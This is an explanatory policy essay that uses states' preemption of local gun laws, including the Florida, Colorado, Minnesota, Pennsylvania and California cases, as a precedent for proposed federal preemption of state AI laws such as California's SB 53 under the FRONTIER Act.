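# State preemption of local gun rules as a precedent for federal preemption of state and city AI rules

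## Who may make rules on guns and on AI

Preemption is the displacement of a lower government's rules by a higher one. In the United States, a state can preempt the rules of its cities and counties, and Congress can preempt those of the states. Most states have used this power to stop their cities from regulating guns. Since 2025, members of Congress and the White House have been trying to stop states and cities from regulating artificial intelligence (AI).

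In February 2018, after a gunman killed seventeen people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, leaders of Coral Gables, a city next to Miami, proposed a ban on military-style assault rifles. They dropped it a month later because state law preempted local gun rules. In *Field of regulation of firearms and ammunition preempted* (2025), a statute that dates from 1987, the Florida Legislature declares that it is "occupying the whole field of regulation of firearms and ammunition". The statute voids city and county ordinances on the sale, ownership, storage or taxation of guns, and officials who knowingly pass one risk personal fines, among other penalties.

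Congress could similarly override California's SB 53. The law requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to report serious safety incidents, and the large ones must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states from keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, lists SB 53 among the laws that the draft would affect most. In July the two members followed the draft with a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption section still covers what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, which is the core of SB 53.

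### Levels of government and forms of preemption

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution grants it. One of these is power over commerce between states, which is the legal basis for the AI bills. The states have a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare. Counties, cities and towns are the level of government below the states.

Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state or local law. A state needs no such clause to override its cities' laws, because American law has traditionally treated a city as a subdivision of the state with no inherent power to act. Congress, by contrast, did not create the states, and the Constitution protects them from some kinds of federal orders. Cities also have a stake in the AI bills. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the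 FRONTIER Act's limits as applying to "any State or political subdivision", which includes cities.

Lawyers sort preemption by how a court recognises it. Express preemption is stated in the statute. Implied preemption is a court's inference, either from a conflict between the two laws or from higher-level law so thorough that the legislature must have meant to leave no room for lower-level rules. Preemption also varies in how much freedom it leaves the lower government, which may go beyond a minimum standard (a floor) but not a maximum (a ceiling). Giffords, an advocacy group for stricter gun laws, has collected statutes and court cases that illustrate nearly every form.

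| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Express | South Dakota forbids counties to pass ordinances that restrict or tax the possession, sale or storage of guns. |
| Implied, from conflict | Connecticut's Supreme Court held in 1984 that a New Haven rule on handgun sales clashed with state law. |
| Implied, from the field | A New York court held in 1994 that the state had taken over the regulation of air guns, so a Rochester rule on them fell. |
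| Floor | New Jersey's Supreme Court in 1973 read a state hunting law as a minimum and let a township's stricter rule stand. |
| Ceiling | Florida forbids cities to add any gun rule to the state's own. |

One statute can fit several of these descriptions. Florida's is express, covers a whole field, and works as a ceiling. It contains almost no rules for gun owners. Instead, it removes local law, and the remaining rules come from other state and federal statutes. A preemption clause can also be part of a long regulatory bill, as in the FRONTIER Act.

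People in the AI debate also use the terms "floor" and "ceiling," though somewhat loosely. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a complaint from Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the June draft would make "a federal ceiling" out of what is now a floor for state AI laws. "Floor" is loose here because the protections Carson had in mind are the states' own laws, not a federal minimum. "Ceiling" is accurate for model development, since states could not set stricter rules there while the clause was in force.

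According to Giffords, Congress has never expressly preempted the broad field of firearms regulation, and courts have refused to infer that it meant to. Federal law overrides a state or local gun law only where the two cannot be reconciled. Almost all gun preemption in the United States therefore consists of states restricting the gun rules cities may make.

### Dillon's Rule and home rule

For much of American history, states seldom had reason to preempt cities. Under Dillon's Rule, named for the nineteenth-century Iowa judge John Dillon, a city has only the powers its state has expressly given it. A city council needed a state statute that let it act on a new subject. Most councils could do little, so local law rarely overlapped with state law.

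Starting in the late nineteenth century, dissatisfaction with this arrangement led states to grant cities home rule, the power to legislate without specific permission for each subject. All but three states now have some version of it, forty-one in their constitutions and six by statute. Its scope varies widely from state to state.

Home rule made conflicts between state and local law common by letting cities act on a subject until something stopped them. Cities began to pass laws on matters where the state also had laws, or had chosen to have none, and courts had to decide which local rules could stand. A legislature that disliked what its cities were doing could no longer rely on their lack of power and had to take the power back, subject by subject. Forty-five states have done so for guns, at least in part. By Giffords' count, 43 preempt all or substantially all local gun regulation, while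 California and Colorado preempt only certain areas. Connecticut, Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have no express gun preemption statute.

States are in a similar position to home-rule cities, but a more secure one. They do not need Congress's permission to regulate AI, and they are generally free to legislate when Congress has not acted.

### Open, concealed and permitless carry

Much of the conflict between states and cities over gun rules concerns guns in public places. Open carry means carrying a firearm visibly in public, usually in a holster or on a sling. Some states count a partly covered gun as openly carried, while others require the whole weapon to show. Walking around with a gun in hand, ready to fire, is brandishing, which can be a serious crime. Concealed carry means carrying a gun so that a casual observer cannot see it.

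Permitless carry means that a person may carry a gun without a permit, unless the law bars that person from having one, as it does for people with felony convictions. It can apply to open carry, concealed carry or both. Texas lets people carry a holstered handgun openly without a permit. Minnesota requires a permit, and Connecticut has generally prohibited open carry since October 2023.

Okaloosa County, on Florida's Gulf coast, banned firearms, trampolines and bounce houses from its beaches and parks. According to Giffords, officials then had to lift the ban on carrying guns because of state preemption, while the ban on trampolines and bounce houses took effect.

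Preemption determines who writes the rules on carrying guns, but not what those rules are. In Florida, the clearest case, the state banned open carry until September 2025, when a state appeals court held the ban unconstitutional. Cities had no power to relax the ban while it stood, and they have none to restore it now. Congress could likewise preempt state AI rules and adopt strict federal rules, weak ones, or none.

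### Three kinds of AI rule

"AI regulation" covers laws with little in common, and federal proposals treat them differently.

Some laws, such as SB 53 and California's AB 2013, govern how companies build models. AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data. A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, listed AB 2013 among the laws that the June draft would preempt. Frontier laws usually define their targets by computing power. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an amount of computing that only a few companies can afford.

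A much larger group of laws governs how people use AI. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites New York University's Center on Tech Policy, which found that 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states barred the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other sexual images of people without their consent. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required advertisers to disclose it.

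Generally applicable laws cover AI even though they were not written for it. Fraud is still illegal when a chatbot delivers the false statement, and a landlord who turns away tenants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a program screened the applicants. One provision of a statute passed in Texas confirms that the state's existing antidiscrimination law applies to AI systems.

The June draft used these categories to set its limits. For three years, it would have preempted state laws specifically about developing models, but not generally applicable laws or laws on the distribution or use of AI products. A preemption statute's savings clause lists the laws that survive. The FRONTIER Act defines the scope of its preemption mainly by subject, namely catastrophic risk. According to a summary by the legislative tracking service BillTrack50, it preserves state authority over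 areas such as consumer protection and the protection of minors.

Some laws do not fit neatly into either category, use or development. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law, which looks like a rule on use if it governs how a company offers the chatbot to the public, but more like a rule on development if the company must retrain or redesign the model before release to comply. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, placed duties both on developers and on businesses that use their systems in decisions about housing, jobs or health care. A judge applying a clause like the June draft's would have to decide which category such a law belongs in, perhaps provision by provision.

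### Guns among the precedents

The question, then, is this: what can the record of state-over-city gun preemption tell a reader about federal-over-state AI preemption?

Supporters of preemption make similar arguments about guns and AI. Florida's legislators gave their purpose as "to provide uniform firearms laws in the state", and defenders of such statutes say that a patchwork of ordinances traps law-abiding gun owners who travel. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Opponents also make similar arguments. Giffords points out that California's requirement of a locking device with every gun purchase began as a local rule, and Carson describes state lawmakers as the backstop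 on technology while Congress has stalled. Gun preemption also has a record to examine, because states have been preempting local gun laws on a large scale since the 1980s.

People debating AI preemption more often compare AI with other technologies than with guns. In a careful study, for example, Fu and Phillips-Robins draw on aviation, food labels, car emissions, genetically modified food, drugs and medical devices, and nuclear power, but not firearms.

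In these cases Congress had broadly three reasons to step in. One was to spare a national industry from having to meet different rules in different states. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that California was a special case. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits, the industry asked for national standards. Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but let California seek a waiver, so manufacturers had two standards to meet instead of many. Food companies made a similar request in the late 1980s, when many states were considering labelling bills. Congress wrote tough federal rules and let the states enforce them but not change them.

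Congress has also acted against a single outlier state. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill barring such state requirements and substituting a far weaker federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins doubt that Congress acted because Vermont was alone, since about half the states had similar measures pending and experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk. Congress acted on drugs and nuclear reactors mainly because few states could have assembled the necessary expertise.

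Two of the study's generalisations matter most for a comparison with guns: Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement, and it rarely takes over an entire policy area. Based on this history, the authors rejected universal preemption for AI for now. They found the case for federal rules strongest in model development, starting with national security and transparency.

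Part of their evidence is now out of date. In September 2025 they described the threat of conflicting state laws on model development as plausible but unrealised, with three states considering bills on the most advanced models. By June 2026 California and New York had laws on these models, and the Illinois legislature had passed a bill. Still, the three measures look much alike. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that California gives developers 15 days to disclose a safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Outside emergencies, a company that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, so the differences fall well short of the confusion that carmakers feared.

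The study understandably leaves out firearms, because it covers what Congress has done to states over new technologies, and guns are not new and Congress has mostly not preempted laws on them. But it therefore misses the kind of preemption on which it has least to offer. Many state legislatures took the whole field of gun regulation away from their cities, often including matters on which the state had no rules of its own. The closest federal counterpart is the ten-year moratorium that the House included in its 2025 budget bill, which would have stopped the enforcement of most state AI laws without supplying federal ones. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1.

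## How states barred cities from regulating guns

For most of American history, towns and cities wrote much of the country's gun law. Communities from colonial Boston to Dodge City and Tombstone usually restricted guns more than the surrounding state or territory did, according to The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence. *State Firearm Preemption Laws*, a fact sheet from Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, describes preemption as a recent break from centuries of local variation.

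Cities had wide room to regulate guns, but state courts set some limits. The law professor Michael O'Shea notes in *Why Firearm Federalism Beats Firearm Localism* (2014) that many early ordinances only banned firing guns in settled areas, as cities in gun-friendly states still do. Courts were less willing to accept bans on carrying guns. In 1902 Idaho's Supreme Court voided a territorial-era law against carrying guns in cities, towns and villages. Courts in Vermont, North Carolina and Tennessee struck down local limits on carrying over the next three decades, and courts in New Mexico and Colorado did the same in the early 1970s. In the 1980s state legislatures began to restrict cities much more tightly than the courts had.

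### Morton Grove and the campaign in the states

In 1981 Morton Grove, Illinois, a small suburb of Chicago, became the first municipality in the country to ban the private possession of handguns, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. Local officials hoped that others would follow. Gun owners challenged the ban under the Second Amendment and lost, so other towns could copy it with some confidence.

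The National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known gun-rights organisation, wanted to stop that from happening. It asked state legislatures to take away all their cities' power to regulate guns, rather than fighting each new ordinance separately. It argued that a "hodgepodge" of local rules would confuse gun owners and that small restrictions would grow into bans. The NRA also worked with the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation through which businesses and state legislators develop model bills. Gun-control groups at the time focused on Congress, where their bills kept failing, and made little effort to build on Morton Grove.

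Seven states expressly limited local gun rules when Morton Grove passed its ban, and twenty-five years later more than forty did. Most of the change had happened by 2002, when forty-one states had at least some preemption, according to a count by the legal scholar Joseph Blocher. Illinois itself added several preemption provisions in 2013, in the law that replaced its statewide ban on carrying guns.

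In 2010 the Supreme Court held in *McDonald v. Chicago* that the Second Amendment binds states and cities as well as the federal government. The ruling made handgun bans like Morton Grove's unconstitutional. The threat of such bans had started the campaign for state preemption, but the campaign grew even after the ruling. Republicans won control of many state legislatures in that year's elections, and during the 2011–2012 sessions lawmakers in nine states introduced bills that followed an ALEC template, the "Consistency of Firearm Regulation Act". Some states also began to add fines and other penalties for cities and officials.

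Republican legislatures passed most of the harsher statutes, often in response to proposals from Democratic cities. But party does not fully explain preemption, since Washington and Maryland, which have strict state gun laws, also broadly preempt city gun rules.

Home rule gave cities little protection. In most states an express preemption clause overrides it. A few state constitutions protect "local affairs" from the legislature, but judges have tended to read the phrase narrowly. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled against Cleveland in 2010, treating the state's preemption clause as part of a general scheme of gun law that included a permit system for carrying handguns. Cleveland lost its handgun registration, its assault-weapons ban and its list of places where people could not bring guns. Pennsylvania's highest court had already dismissed a similar home-rule argument as "frivolous".

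### Four kinds of statute

The statutes that came out of this campaign differ in how much local power they remove.

| Form | Examples | What the state took |
|---|---|---|
| None | Connecticut, Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York | Nothing expressly. A court may still find that a local rule conflicts with state law. |
| Specific | California, Colorado | Named subjects only. In California these include registration of commercially made guns and licensing of handguns for use on private property. |
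| Partial | Wisconsin, South Carolina, Texas | Most gun regulation, with exceptions. Texas bars local rules "relating to" firearms or ammunition. South Carolina's list runs "transfer, ownership, possession, carrying, or transportation", but cities may temporarily restrict open carry at some public events. |
| Absolute | Pennsylvania, Florida | All of it, on the face of the text. Pennsylvania's municipalities may not "in any manner regulate" the lawful ownership, possession, transfer or transportation of guns. |

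The line between partial and absolute preemption is blurry. Wisconsin's statute is partial, but its list of forbidden subjects includes "sale, purchase, purchase delay, transfer, ownership, use, keeping, possession, bearing" and more. Minnesota's clause sounds absolute but exempts local rules on firing guns and local rules identical to state law. An exception can also be too expensive for cities to use. In 2017 Tennessee let cities keep guns out of public buildings, parks and buses, but only if they installed metal detectors and hired guards.

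Published counts of states that preempt local gun rules vary because sources define preemption differently and because the law has changed. The count of 45 includes California and Colorado, while the count of 43 leaves them out. Pew counted 42 states in 2021, when it still listed Nebraska among the places where cities could pass tighter rules. At the time, Nebraska only barred cities from interfering with state concealed-carry permits. It has since adopted broad preemption, which accounts for the rise to 43. In May 2026, MPR News (2026) reported a count of 42 from Everytown, which may define preemption slightly differently.

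States have rarely moved toward allowing more local gun rules. Colorado left the group of states with broad preemption in 2021, and California, already permissive toward local rules, loosened its preemption statute in 2022. California cities may go beyond state law except in a few areas such as licensing, permits and registration.

### The case for uniform rules

Blocher's 2013 article *Firearm Localism* urged courts to defer to city gun laws and urged legislatures to revise or repeal broad preemption. In a reply, O'Shea gives the most developed version of the argument about gun owners who travel.

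O'Shea accepts that Americans disagree about guns and that letting different places have different laws can reduce the conflict. But O'Shea thinks this works only if the places are large enough for people to live their daily lives in. Most Americans commute, and more than a quarter work outside their home county at least once a week. A trip to a shop, a restaurant or a friend's house may cross several municipal boundaries. Someone who carries a gun for self-defence would have to know the rules in each place, and might reasonably give up carrying. Ohio has 88 counties and more than 900 cities and towns, so without preemption about a thousand times as many bodies could make gun rules there.

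The penalties for a mistake could be severe. When O'Shea wrote, a carry permit from upstate New York was not valid in New York City without the city's endorsement. A permit holder who took a gun there without that endorsement faced up to fifteen years in prison for a first offence.

The Ohio figure somewhat overstates how many places would regulate guns, because it counts all those that could. A rural town whose residents like the state's gun laws has no reason to pass an ordinance. Still, the New York example shows that one strict city is enough to get a traveller into legal trouble, especially if it is the city where people work.

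A more serious weakness is that the argument covers only some gun rules. It fits rules on carrying guns in public and on possessing them, since a visitor can break those without knowing it. It hardly applies to an ordinance on the records a gun shop must keep, or to one that requires residents to report stolen guns, because a commuter doesn't break either by driving through town. Absolute statutes void these ordinances too, often where the state has no rule of its own. Most legislatures therefore passed statutes much broader than the needs of travellers would justify.

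Supporters also describe preemption as protection for a constitutional right. Since 2010, however, gun owners have been able to challenge city laws directly under the Second Amendment. O'Shea replied in 2014 that lower courts rarely took such challenges seriously and had upheld, for example, New York City's $340 fee for a three-year permit to keep a handgun at home. That reply is weaker now because the Supreme Court, in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), required governments to show that their gun laws fit the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation. Preemption is still quicker and cheaper for a gun owner than a constitutional lawsuit. A legislature may also choose to protect gun rights more than the Constitution does, but the Second Amendment does not require states to preempt city gun laws.

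### The case for local rules

Localists cite the same disagreement as a reason to let local governments set their own gun rules. In one national survey, 46 percent of people in rural areas owned a gun, compared with 28 percent in suburbs and 19 percent in cities. In another, 56 percent of city dwellers wanted stricter gun control, compared with 34 percent of rural respondents. When a state sets one rule for everyone, one of these groups has to live with a law it dislikes, whereas local rules could give each group more of what it wants.

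The harm from guns also varies by place. City teenagers are nearly eight times as likely as rural ones to need hospital treatment after a firearm assault, while the rate of gun suicide among rural young people is about twice the urban rate. A council trying to reduce street shootings would have reason to choose different measures from one trying to prevent suicides.

Kansas City, Missouri, recorded 182 killings in 2020, the most in its history. Its mayor, Quinton Lucas, then argued for local power to keep guns from domestic abusers and minors and to track stolen guns, all of which Missouri law blocked.

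California gives its cities more freedom, and San Diego became the first of them to ban ghost guns, which people assemble at home and which have no serial number. San Diego police had seized 53 of them in 2018 and 428 by the autumn of 2021, when the council acted. Allison Anderman of Giffords told Pew that the state adopted many policies its cities had tried first. This is reasonable evidence that local rules can spread, though it does not show how well they work.

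Evidence on whether local control saves lives is limited. The Trace points out that the five states with no express preemption have the lowest rates of gun death. Those states also have strict statewide gun laws, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of letting cities regulate guns.

O'Shea raises a different objection, that a local majority may impose its preferred gun law on neighbours who have more at stake than a rural hunter would. In a survey of first-time gun buyers, about 60 percent of those in cities gave self-defence or home defence as their main reason, compared with 52.5 percent in rural areas. City gun laws tend to target the handguns and semiautomatic rifles that such buyers want. Under local control, people within the same city would still disagree about gun laws.

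Guns also move easily between cities. A resident of a city that bans a rifle can often buy one in the next town. When Colorado returned power over guns to its cities in 2021, Rachel Friend, a council member in Boulder, seemed to recognise this and planned to work with neighbouring towns on a regional approach.

### Colorado's repeal

Boulder banned assault weapons in 2018, after the Parkland shooting. In March 2021 a state court blocked the ban under Colorado's preemption statute. Less than two weeks later a gunman killed ten people at a Boulder supermarket with an AR-15-style firearm. The local ban would probably not have prevented the attack, according to Pew, but the timing made an obscure statute a political issue. Steve Fenberg, who represented Boulder and led the Democratic majority in the state Senate, co-sponsored a bill to repeal the statute. The House passed it 39 to 24 and the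 Senate 20 to 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Local Regulation Of Firearms* (2021), and the governor signed it on June 19, about seven weeks after it was introduced.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-256* (2021) lets cities and counties regulate or prohibit the sale, purchase, transfer and possession of guns, ammunition and accessories, unless another state law expressly forbids it. The state had previously limited how strict local rules could be. Now Boulder, for example, may ban a rifle that the state allows, but local rules may not be less restrictive than state law.

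The act also lets local governments, special districts and the boards of public universities bar people with concealed-carry permits from carrying in a building or a specific area. The state still decides who gets a permit, so that an applicant's chances do not depend on where they live.

Legislators also repealed the statute's finding that differences between local laws prevent citizens from knowing when they are breaking one. They replaced it with a declaration that local officials are "uniquely equipped" to decide what rules their communities need, but that the state also has an interest because people can easily carry guns from one place to another.

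Although the legislature dropped that finding, it kept several protections for the people the finding described:

- According to Giffords' *Local Authority to Regulate Firearms in Colorado*, the repeal left in place a state law that stops cities from restricting travel with a gun in a private vehicle.
- A city may impose criminal penalties under its rules on sale, purchase, transfer or possession only on someone who "knew or reasonably should have known" that the conduct was illegal.
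- Where a local body bans concealed carry, it must post signs at the public entrances. A first violation can bring a civil fine of no more than $50 and no jail time. Someone who refuses to leave may face criminal penalties.

Under the act, a local body may ban concealed guns in a building or a specific area, but apparently not in a whole county, and a permit holder who misses the sign risks a small fine. Jerry Sonnenberg, a Republican state senator who voted against the bill, told Pew that anyone who could legally carry a concealed gun at home would become a criminal on entering a county that banned it, which is not true of permit holders.

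Sonnenberg's worry is more justified for bans on possession. A "reasonably should have known" standard protects gun owners less than one that requires actual knowledge. A court could decide that a gun owner who moved to Boulder should have looked up the rules, even if it would excuse a weekend visitor. The act also does not require the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, which approves gun purchases, to consider local law, so a buyer can pass the state background check and still break an ordinance.

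Even so, Colorado's statute is the best available test of the uniformity argument, because it separates protecting travellers who unknowingly break local gun rules from deciding who should make gun policy. The legislature dealt with most of the travellers' problem through rules on vehicles, signs and knowledge of the local law, and still gave cities wide power over guns.

### Local bans that wait for the state

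No other state has repealed its preemption law to the same extent. A bill to let cities regulate guns failed in Washington State in 2023, and a Missouri legislator could not get a committee hearing for a similar proposal.

In August 2025, a mass shooting at Annunciation Catholic Church in Minneapolis killed two children and injured 21 other people. Mayors from the area asked the Minnesota legislature to lift the state's bar on local gun laws, without success. Some then turned to passing gun bans that would take effect only if the state allowed them.

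St. Paul passed its ordinance first, by a unanimous vote on November 12, 2025. It bans assault weapons, ghost guns and binary triggers, which fire one shot when pulled and another when released. It also bars guns from public city property such as libraries and parks. None of these rules takes effect until the legislature repeals the preemption statute or authorises similar local rules. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul backs ban on assault-style guns in public* reported that "in practice, nothing will happen." The City of Saint Paul said it was working with leaders from 17 other cities on similar measures, and Minneapolis passed its own contingent ban in May 2026.

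The Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus, a gun-rights group, sued St. Paul on the day of the vote. In January 2026 Judge Leonardo Castro declined to temporarily block the ordinance (Ramsey County District Court, 2026). In May he denied the city's request to dismiss the case.

St. Paul had argued that an ordinance it cannot enforce does not regulate anything. In the Ramsey County District Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Castro answered that the city had confused enforcing an ordinance with having the authority to pass it. Minnesota's statute removes the power to pass "any order, ordinance or regulation" on guns outside its two exceptions, and, Castro wrote, "There are no exceptions for contingent ordinances." On this reading, the ordinance was void from the moment the council passed it and could not take effect later. Castro also found that the ban on guns in parks and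 libraries would limit the use of state carry permits, in violation of a separate statute.

The Caucus said its members were already changing how they carried and stored guns because they could not tell when the ordinance would apply. The ordinance does not name an official to decide whether a new state law is similar enough to trigger it.

Castro's order allows the lawsuit to continue but does not strike the ordinance down, and a judge at that stage must accept the plaintiff's factual claims as true. St. Paul appealed on June 10. By late July the Court of Appeals had not announced whether it would hear the case, according to the Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus' *MN Gun Owners Caucus v. City of Saint Paul (Preemption)*. Even if the city lost, the council could pass the same text again if the legislature ever repealed preemption.

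Repeal is much harder to get. The repeal bill, HF3351, stalled in a state House committee on a 6–6 party-line vote, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. Its supporters expect to try again in 2027.

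## Why open-carry rules still vary after preemption

Minnesota and Wisconsin both stop their cities from writing most gun rules, but each state's preemption statute applies only within its own borders. Carrying a handgun openly in St. Paul requires a state permit. In Hudson, Wisconsin, about half an hour's drive east, an adult who may lawfully own a handgun can carry it openly on the street without a permit.

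At best, state preemption gives gun owners one set of rules per state. Bills for national carry reciprocity, which would require states to honour each other's carry permits, have not become law. Some states that preempt most local gun law still have different open-carry rules for particular cities or counties.

### The pattern among the states

The table covers an adult over 21 with no criminal record who carries a loaded handgun in a visible holster on an ordinary public street. States have further rules for rifles, younger adults and places such as schools.

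| Open carry of a handgun | States |
|---|---|
| Legal without a licence, with few or no local exceptions (34) | Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas, Delaware, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Michigan, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, North Carolina, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Vermont, Washington, West Virginia, Wisconsin, Wyoming |
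| Legal without a licence in most of the state, with notable local exceptions (6) | Colorado, Missouri, Oregon, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Virginia |
| Legal only with a licence (4) | Hawaii, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Rhode Island |
| Illegal for most or all residents (6) | California, Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York |

States are still changing their open-carry rules in different directions. According to a January 2026 federal appeals opinion quoted in *Another Victory in a Case On Which I Worked* (Cramer, 2026), Kansas began to allow open carry without a permit in 2015 and Texas did so in 2021. Connecticut restricted open carry in 2023.

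Whether a state allows open carry does not follow from whether it preempts local gun rules. Maryland, which preempts broadly, does not let people carry handguns openly, while Massachusetts, which has no express preemption statute, allows open carry with a licence.

A federal preemption clause on AI would bind all fifty states at once, which no state law can do. Differences would remain only where the clause left states room to act, as several states have left their cities room to regulate open carry.

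### Where cities may still restrict open carry

Missouri voids almost all local gun rules but lets cities and counties regulate open carry, and several do. Local open-carry bans don't apply to people with a carry permit, who must show it if a police officer asks. Missouri does not require a permit to carry a concealed gun, and cities cannot require one either. A person without a permit can therefore comply with an open-carry ban by covering the holster with a jacket, and still carry the gun in the city.

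Oregon's preemption law has an exception that lets cities and counties restrict loaded guns in public places, but not unloaded ones. People with a state concealed-handgun licence are exempt from these local restrictions. Portland is among the cities that have used this power, but a visitor without a licence may still openly carry an unloaded pistol there.

Both states have largely dealt with the complaint that travellers cannot keep track of local rules. In each, a single state permit exempts its holder from local limits on open carry, so only people without a permit need to learn where those limits apply. Like Colorado's signs and small fines for permit holders, this exemption protects many travellers while leaving cities some power.

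South Carolina's exception for public events is much smaller, since it covers only those with a city permit, such as parades, festivals and rallies.

Denver kept its ban on open carry through a lawsuit. In 2003, Colorado's legislature passed a broad preemption statute that let cities prohibit open carry only in buildings or specific areas, with signs at the entrances. Denver already banned it citywide and sued under the home-rule provisions of the state constitution. In 2004, a trial judge ruled that Denver could keep the ban, partly because the city is much more densely populated than the rest of the state and has more violent crime. The state appealed, and in 2006 the Colorado Supreme Court split three to three, with one justice not taking part, which left the trial judge's ruling in place.

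Denver won a rare home-rule victory over gun preemption, but only by a tie. Because no majority of the court adopted the judge's reasoning, other Colorado cities could not rely on the case as binding precedent and had to wait for the 2021 repeal.

### Where the state writes a local rule

A state can also create local variation itself. Virginia's legislature named a group of cities and counties, including Richmond, Norfolk and Fairfax County, and barred people there from carrying certain loaded weapons in public. The rule covered shotguns with large magazines and some semiautomatic guns, such as those with magazines holding more than 20 rounds. It exempted people with concealed-carry permits and usually didn't apply to an ordinary holstered pistol.

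#### Philadelphia

Pennsylvania voids Philadelphia's own gun ordinances, but a state law requires a licence to carry a gun on public streets or public property in a "city of the first class", a category that contains only Philadelphia. Elsewhere in the state, people may carry openly without a licence from the age of 18. The state does not issue carry licences to anyone under 21, so most people aged 18 to 20 cannot lawfully carry a gun in Philadelphia.

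Police arrested Riyaadh Sumpter after seeing the handle of a handgun sticking out of his waistband on a Philadelphia street. He told them he carried it for self-defence because of shootings in the area. A court convicted him of carrying without a licence and gave him twelve months' probation.

In June 2025 a panel of the Superior Court, one of Pennsylvania's intermediate appeals courts, threw out the sentence. The court had upheld the same law in 2014, when it asked only whether the legislature had a rational reason for treating Philadelphia differently and accepted the city's rate of gun violence as one. Stabile (2025), in *Commonwealth v. Sumpter*, wrote for the new panel that this test no longer applied because the US Supreme Court's *Bruen* ruling had since recognised a right to carry guns outside the home. The state therefore had to show that a licence rule for one city was narrowly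 tailored to a compelling purpose, and the panel held that it was not.

Stabile also drew on the 1996 case in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld preemption against Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, reasoning that a constitutional right must have the same protection in every part of the state. The panel used that reasoning against a rule that the state legislature had written for one of the two cities.

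The panel considered only how the law applied to Sumpter, who carried openly without a licence, so its ruling did not void the law for everyone. Other panels have continued to uphold convictions, and in March 2026 *Commonwealth v. Carlton* (Nichols, 2026) affirmed a sentence under the same law. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether the licence rule denies people in Philadelphia equal protection in *Commonwealth v. Livingston*. According to *Commonwealth v. Caruso* (Lane, 2026), it has put the state's appeal in Sumpter's case on hold until it decides *Livingston*. Lane dissented in Sumpter's case and still argues that the right to carry guns does not rule out every kind of licensing.

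Until the justices rule, an unlicensed person who carries openly in Philadelphia can still face arrest and conviction.

#### California

California state law sets different open-carry rules for counties depending on their population. To carry a handgun in public, a person needs one of two licences from local police or a sheriff. Officials must issue a concealed-carry licence to anyone who meets the requirements, and it is valid throughout the state. An open-carry licence is available only in counties with fewer than 200,000 people and is valid only in the county where it was issued.

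California's larger counties contain roughly 95 percent of the state's residents, as VanDyke (2026) noted in *Baird v. Bonta*. Even in the small counties, officials have never issued an open-carry licence, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2026). Openly carrying an unloaded handgun is a separate offence in California, as JURIST's *US appeals court strikes down California’s urban open-carry ban* (2026) explains.

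Mark Baird, who lives in Siskiyou County in California's far north, which has about 44,000 people, sued in 2019 for the right to carry a gun openly throughout the state without a licence. In January 2026, a three-judge federal panel ruled that the ban on open carry in larger counties violated the Second Amendment. Police never had to apply the ruling, because the appeals court vacated it on April 15, before the procedure for putting it into effect was complete, according to the California Department of Justice's *California's Firearm Open Carry Laws Currently Remain in Effect* (2026).

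An eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit reheard *Baird v. Bonta* and upheld the open-carry ban, nine to two, on December 8, 2026. The majority agreed that the Second Amendment presumptively protects open carry. But it found a national tradition of regulating how people carry guns, so a state that generally allows concealed carry may restrict open carry. Judge Kenneth Lee dissented, calling the ban ahistorical and arguing that a few words in *Bruen* about the "manner" of carrying could not justify it.

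In *California Gun Ruling Could Impact Nine States, Reach Supreme Court Fight* (Paoletto, 2026), Hayley Lawrence, director of the Duke Center for Firearms Law, says that states must allow either open or concealed carry. The California ruling applies in all nine western states in the court's circuit. It does not require any of them to ban open carry, but it would help a state that wanted to. According to the January opinion, California was the only one of the nine that had banned open carry for most residents.

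### Florida after its ban fell

On July 4, 2022, Stanley McDaniels stood at a major intersection in downtown Pensacola with a visible, holstered pistol and a copy of the US Constitution. Newsday's *Appeals court finds Florida's open carry ban unconstitutional* (2025) reports that his arrest and conviction led to the ruling that ended the state's open-carry ban. The maximum penalty for violating the ban was a $500 fine or 60 days in jail, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida touts ‘big win’ for Second Amendment after court throws out open carry ban*.

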